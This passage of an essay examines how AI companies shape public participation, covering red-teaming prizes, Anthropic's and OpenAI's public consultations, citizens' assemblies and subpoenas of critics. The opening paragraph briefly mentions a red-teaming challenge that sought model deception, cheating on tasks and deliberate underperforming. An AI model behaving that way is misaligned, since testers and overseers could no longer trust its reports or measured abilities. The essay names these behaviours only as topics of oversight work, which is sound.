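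A company can also decide what volunteers look for. In August 2025 OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes for finding vulnerabilities in its downloadable gpt-oss models, such as deception, cheating on tasks and underperforming on purpose. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, welcomed the invitation to outsiders but noted that it didn't emphasise harms such as child sexual abuse material, misinformation and harmful attachment to chatbots. Entrants had to find problems that nobody had reported, yet it was unclear which problems OpenAI already knew about or what it had done about them. Weedon wanted to know which findings led to changes, because otherwise outsiders can't tell real safety work from "accountability theater".

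OpenAI's choice of topics is defensible. A model that deceives its testers could be very dangerous, and rewarding only new discoveries avoids paying for the same jailbreak repeatedly. Anyone could also download the models and study the neglected harms without permission. But prize money influences what people study, and OpenAI decided where it went even though it had the most to lose from an embarrassing finding.

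Public red-teaming also has a more general limit on its scope. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025), which drew on 26 interviews and observations of three public red-teaming events, concluded that such events let the public evaluate systems companies have already built, but not shape those still in development. For example, volunteers can tell a company that its chatbot gives bad medical advice, but nobody asks them whether it should give medical advice at all.

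A company that owns the data can influence what researchers are able to find. In 2021 Facebook admitted that data it had given to academics studying misinformation left out about half of its American users. Fabio Giglietto, an Italian researcher, had noticed that the numbers didn't match a report Facebook had published. Facebook blamed a technical error, and there is no evidence of deceit. Without the published report to compare against, the academics might never have found out that data was missing.

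Some developers' bounties bind testers to secrecy, and commercial secrecy limits company staff too. *Going public* (Groves, 2023), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, draws on interviews with nine people who worked on public participation in commercial AI labs and three outside experts. They described a lack of resources, isolation from product teams, and commercial sensitivities that limited what staff could do. The labs used participation only occasionally and without common standards. An organiser's contact at a company may therefore be enthusiastic but unable to say what happened to the results.

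Companies also hire people who are good at this work. Alex Albert, who as a student ran a public collection of jailbreaks, joined Anthropic in 2023. Saffron Huang co-founded the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that worked with Anthropic on its best-known public consultation, and later joined the company. Nothing suggests that Anthropic hired either person to silence them, and they may do more good inside the company. But a small project can lose its best tester or its founder this way, and some of the remaining volunteers may go easy on a company they hope to work for.

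A company can also cite a participation exercise as evidence that the public has a say. OpenAI publishes rules for how its models should behave, called the Model Spec. Its *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes public consultations as a way to "help keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves. Whether that description is fair depends on how much control the participants had.

### Arnstein's ladder

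In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizen participation, published a scale for judging such claims. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* was mainly about urban renewal, where officials often invited poor residents to meetings without giving them any power over the plans. The ladder has eight rungs in three groups.

| Group | Rungs, from lowest to highest | What participants can do |
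|---|---|---|
| Non-participation | Manipulation, therapy | Listen while officials try to change their minds |
| Tokenism | Informing, consultation, placation | Hear about the plans, comment, and at most advise |
| Citizen power | Partnership, delegated power, citizen control | Negotiate, hold most of the votes, or run the programme |

Arnstein counted consultation as tokenism because people can speak but have no guarantee that anyone will act on what they say. With placation, a few people advise or join a committee, but officials keep the right to decide. Partnership begins when officials can no longer change the agreed terms on their own. Groves describes We Can Make, a scheme in Bristol, as an example of close collaboration. Residents worked with architects to design affordable homes for their neighbourhood.

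The ladder measures how much say people have in a decision, not how independent they are. A volunteer with a seat on a company's board would be high on the ladder but might have to keep the company's secrets. OpenAI never invited The Midas Project to decide anything, so it isn't on the ladder at all, but it can accuse OpenAI of breaking the law without risking a seat. A check needs someone who is free to object, so a watchdog shouldn't give up that freedom just to move up the ladder from consultation to placation.

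### When developers ask for the public's values

The most carefully documented consultation is the one Anthropic ran with the Collective Intelligence Project in 2023. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a written set of principles. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 American adults to help write an alternative. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but it excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI.

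Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own after 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed duplicates and statements that were offensive, irrelevant or hard to understand, which left 275. Software then sorted participants into two groups according to how they had voted, and gave each statement a score:

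score = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

The rule stops a large group from outvoting a smaller one. The cut-off was about 0.72, so a statement with 90% support in both groups would score 0.81 and pass. One with 100% support in the larger group and 50% in the smaller would score 0.50 and fail, even though about 82% of all participants agreed with it.

The organisers still made many choices. They wrote 21 statements to start the discussion, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution, and they kept 95 ideas to match the number in that constitution. They dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" because new principles wouldn't give the model a way to do so. Huang and colleagues disclosed these choices and published the data, so critics can test how much the choices mattered.

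The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The constitutions shared about half their concepts, but the public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested and performed about as well as the other model in language and maths. But the researchers had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution, and they left the models to resolve conflicts between principles.

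Participants had something close to delegated power within the experiment, because their principles went into training with little rewording, but they had no such power over Anthropic's products. In 2024 the company added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 it published a new 79-page constitution. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Abiri (2026) complains that the new document doesn't mention the experiment and leaves no doubt that "Anthropic decides."

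Abiri also argues that the company's product side ignored the evidence. Abiri overlooks the change in 2024, and Anthropic could have used ideas from the experiment in the new constitution without crediting it. The complaint about authority is stronger. Participants could not require the company to adopt anything, and Anthropic has acknowledged that some specialised models don't fully fit the constitution. Publishing the rules lets people see what the company decided without giving them any part in the decision.

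In 2023, OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for designing democratic ways to set rules for AI. Nearly 1,000 teams and individuals applied, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). The company limited the subject to how models behave, although it recognised that usage guidelines and economic effects could also benefit from democratic oversight, as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. It said at the start that the results would not be binding. Pilot studies with about 1,000 people followed, and they informed some of the rule changes in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025).

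OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a fuller attempt that August. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had picked, and explained their choices. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, which the participants did not review themselves. They agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time, and OpenAI concluded that they largely agreed with its rules.

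This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the ranking model had already been trained on human preference data, which OpenAI conceded probably influenced how the model interpreted the rules. The model might therefore have matched people's choices even where the Spec was too vague to determine a ranking.

Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the company clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. Many participants also wanted the models to write more political content tailored to particular people, which OpenAI rejected, and erotica for consenting adults, which it postponed. OpenAI didn't check with the participants that the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

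OpenAI may well have been right to refuse on tailored political content. Participants judged each answer separately, so they had no particular reason to think about someone sending a million different messages to a million voters. OpenAI also published its reasons for refusing, so outsiders can dispute them. But participants could only comment, so the exercise was consultation on Arnstein's ladder.

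The largest exercise is a study of what Claude users hope and fear from AI, which Anthropic published in March 2026. It had nearly 81,000 participants, according to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page. The foreword to the *2026 Public Benefit Report*, Anthropic's assessment of its own progress, quotes some of them, including a worker in Colombia who had gained time to cook with their mother. The study had about 80 times as many participants as the 2023 experiment, but they were customers who had accepted an invitation, so they don't represent the public. They also had no vote on any rule. Their answers may well help Anthropic improve Claude, but they aren't evidence that the public has any control over the company.

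### Assemblies outside the companies

People may ask for different things when an AI company isn't asking the questions. In May 2026 California invited all its residents to discuss AI through its online programme, Engaged California. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three themes with the strongest support: holding AI companies responsible for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely. One participant wanted the state to make companies "open up their black box".

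An exercise about how a chatbot should answer could hardly have produced these demands. However, participants chose to join, so the results may not reflect Californians in general. The state also kept the final say, and the governor's office said only that the recommendations would help guide policy.

A citizens' assembly reduces self-selection by choosing its members by lot so that they resemble the population, although people can still decline. Members hear from experts, debate for several days and vote on recommendations. That gives them time to weigh trade-offs that OpenAI's participants never considered. Organisers still have a lot of influence, since they write the question and choose the experts.

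Belgium held a 60-member panel of this kind on AI in early 2024, while it chaired the Council of the European Union. Negotiators had already agreed on the EU's AI Act in December 2023, so the panel was too late to influence its main terms. Ireland's assembly on abortion was more closely connected to a decision. Parliament set it up in 2016 with 99 citizens and a chair, and promised to respond. The assembly recommended changing the law, a parliamentary committee examined its proposals, and voters changed the constitution in 2018. An assembly on AI would similarly need a legislature or regulator to promise a response before it began.

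Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, wants community assemblies and global deliberation to be a central part of international talks on AI. In September 2026 it was still designing a toolkit for running the assemblies. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes an assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both frontier developers and national governments. Developers would find such an assembly hard to capture, but they could ignore its decisions unless governments made them law.

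### Legal pressure on critics

Companies can also make it harder for their critics to stay independent. In 2025 OpenAI served subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, on several nonprofits that had criticised its plans to restructure as a more conventional company. They included the Midas Project and Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Tyler Johnston, who runs Midas, said OpenAI wanted a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had spoken to about the restructuring. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the company also asked for private messages about SB 53, which Encode was supporting.

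Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over the restructuring at the time, and Encode had filed a brief on his side. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that subpoenas are normal in a lawsuit and that the company wanted to know who was funding the groups. Both groups said Musk was not funding them.

A company can fairly ask whether its opponent in court is paying its critics, and the public would want to know too, but questions about funding would have been enough for that. Asking for a list of everyone a watchdog has talked to goes much further, and could discourage employees from talking to it. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great". Whatever OpenAI intended, answering a subpoena takes a tiny organisation's time and money, and Johnston said Midas had trouble getting insurance afterwards. The subpoena didn't silence Midas, which accused OpenAI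 of breaking SB 53 months later.

### What cooperation can bring

Defenders of cooperation reply that outsiders who keep their distance give up access and fixes they can't get any other way. Nobody outside Anthropic could have trained two otherwise identical versions of its model on different constitutions. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) said it joined that experiment because AI would affect how people work and communicate on a huge scale, making public input crucial. Some faults also get fixed sooner when critics help. For example, the researchers who showed how to rig Chatbot Arena's votes then worked with its developers on defences.

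More recently, three outside research groups designed their own studies of how people use Claude and analyzed data that Anthropic collected for them, as described in the company's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). The usual alternatives are the companies' own analyses, which often address questions the companies chose, and public collections of conversations, which contain too much casual use. The groups received only aggregate data, so they had to trust Anthropic's collection, much as the academics had to trust Facebook's. Even so, they could study real use, which a hostile group could not have done.

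A reviewer can also cooperate with a company and still criticize it, as METR did in its review of Anthropic's risk report. But a volunteer group should get the terms in writing from the company itself, because other companies may not allow criticism as Anthropic did then. Nor should the group rely on a sympathetic employee, whose team could be cut. Groves points out that Meta dissolved its responsible innovation team in 2022 and Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in 2023.

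### What an organiser can do

An organiser should first limit how much money comes from any one developer. Suppose a project spends $600,000 a year and has $150,000 in reserve. If a developer that supplied 40% of the budget withdrew, the project would lose $20,000 a month, and the reserve would cover the gap for seven and a half months. If the developer had supplied 10%, the reserve would last two and a half years. Free computing and API credits should count as funding too. The limit would make the project smaller and require more time for applications and reports to funders. Taking money from several developers reduces the influence of each, but it doesn't help with questions that all of them would rather avoid, such as whether they should train more powerful models at all.

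The first contract with a company should set out the group's right to publish. The company could read a draft, correct mistakes and ask for a fixed delay, perhaps 30 days, while it repairs a dangerous fault. It should have no veto over the conclusions, and the group should be free to tell readers what kind of material it left out. Some developers will refuse access on these terms, and the group will then have to use ordinary user accounts and settle for narrower findings.

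Organisers can keep control of the scope by writing down their questions before approaching a company and publishing any that the company refuses to allow. A contest could also reserve a fifth of its prize money for harms that nobody has listed. This makes results harder to compare, and volunteers who disregard the company's advice may spend weeks on a fault that its staff have already fixed.

The group should own its data and publish as much as it safely can, withholding personal details and prompts that produce weapon instructions. A university or government institute could hold the full set, so that someone other than the developer can check it. Secure storage costs money, and most readers will have to trust whoever holds the withheld part. Published prompts also stop being useful as tests once developers train on them.

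Everyone who designs tests or judges results should disclose any grants from AI companies, shares in them or job talks with them, and step aside from work on a company they have a stake in. Publishing a list of donors would also answer the question OpenAI said it was asking, though it might not prevent a subpoena. Some donors will prefer to give elsewhere, and a small project may have to wait for a replacement whenever one of its few experts steps aside.

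Finally, before the group comes to depend on the company, it should agree on what would make it leave. It might leave if the company suppresses a conclusion, punishes a tester, or twice misses the agreed date for answering a serious finding. In 2020, the digital rights group Access Now left the Partnership on AI, a body founded by large technology companies, because it didn't think the partnership was changing its corporate members' attitudes. A group that leaves loses its access and any influence it had, and the company may find a more agreeable partner. A threat to leave is credible only if the group can carry on afterwards, so it should always keep some tests that need only an ordinary account.
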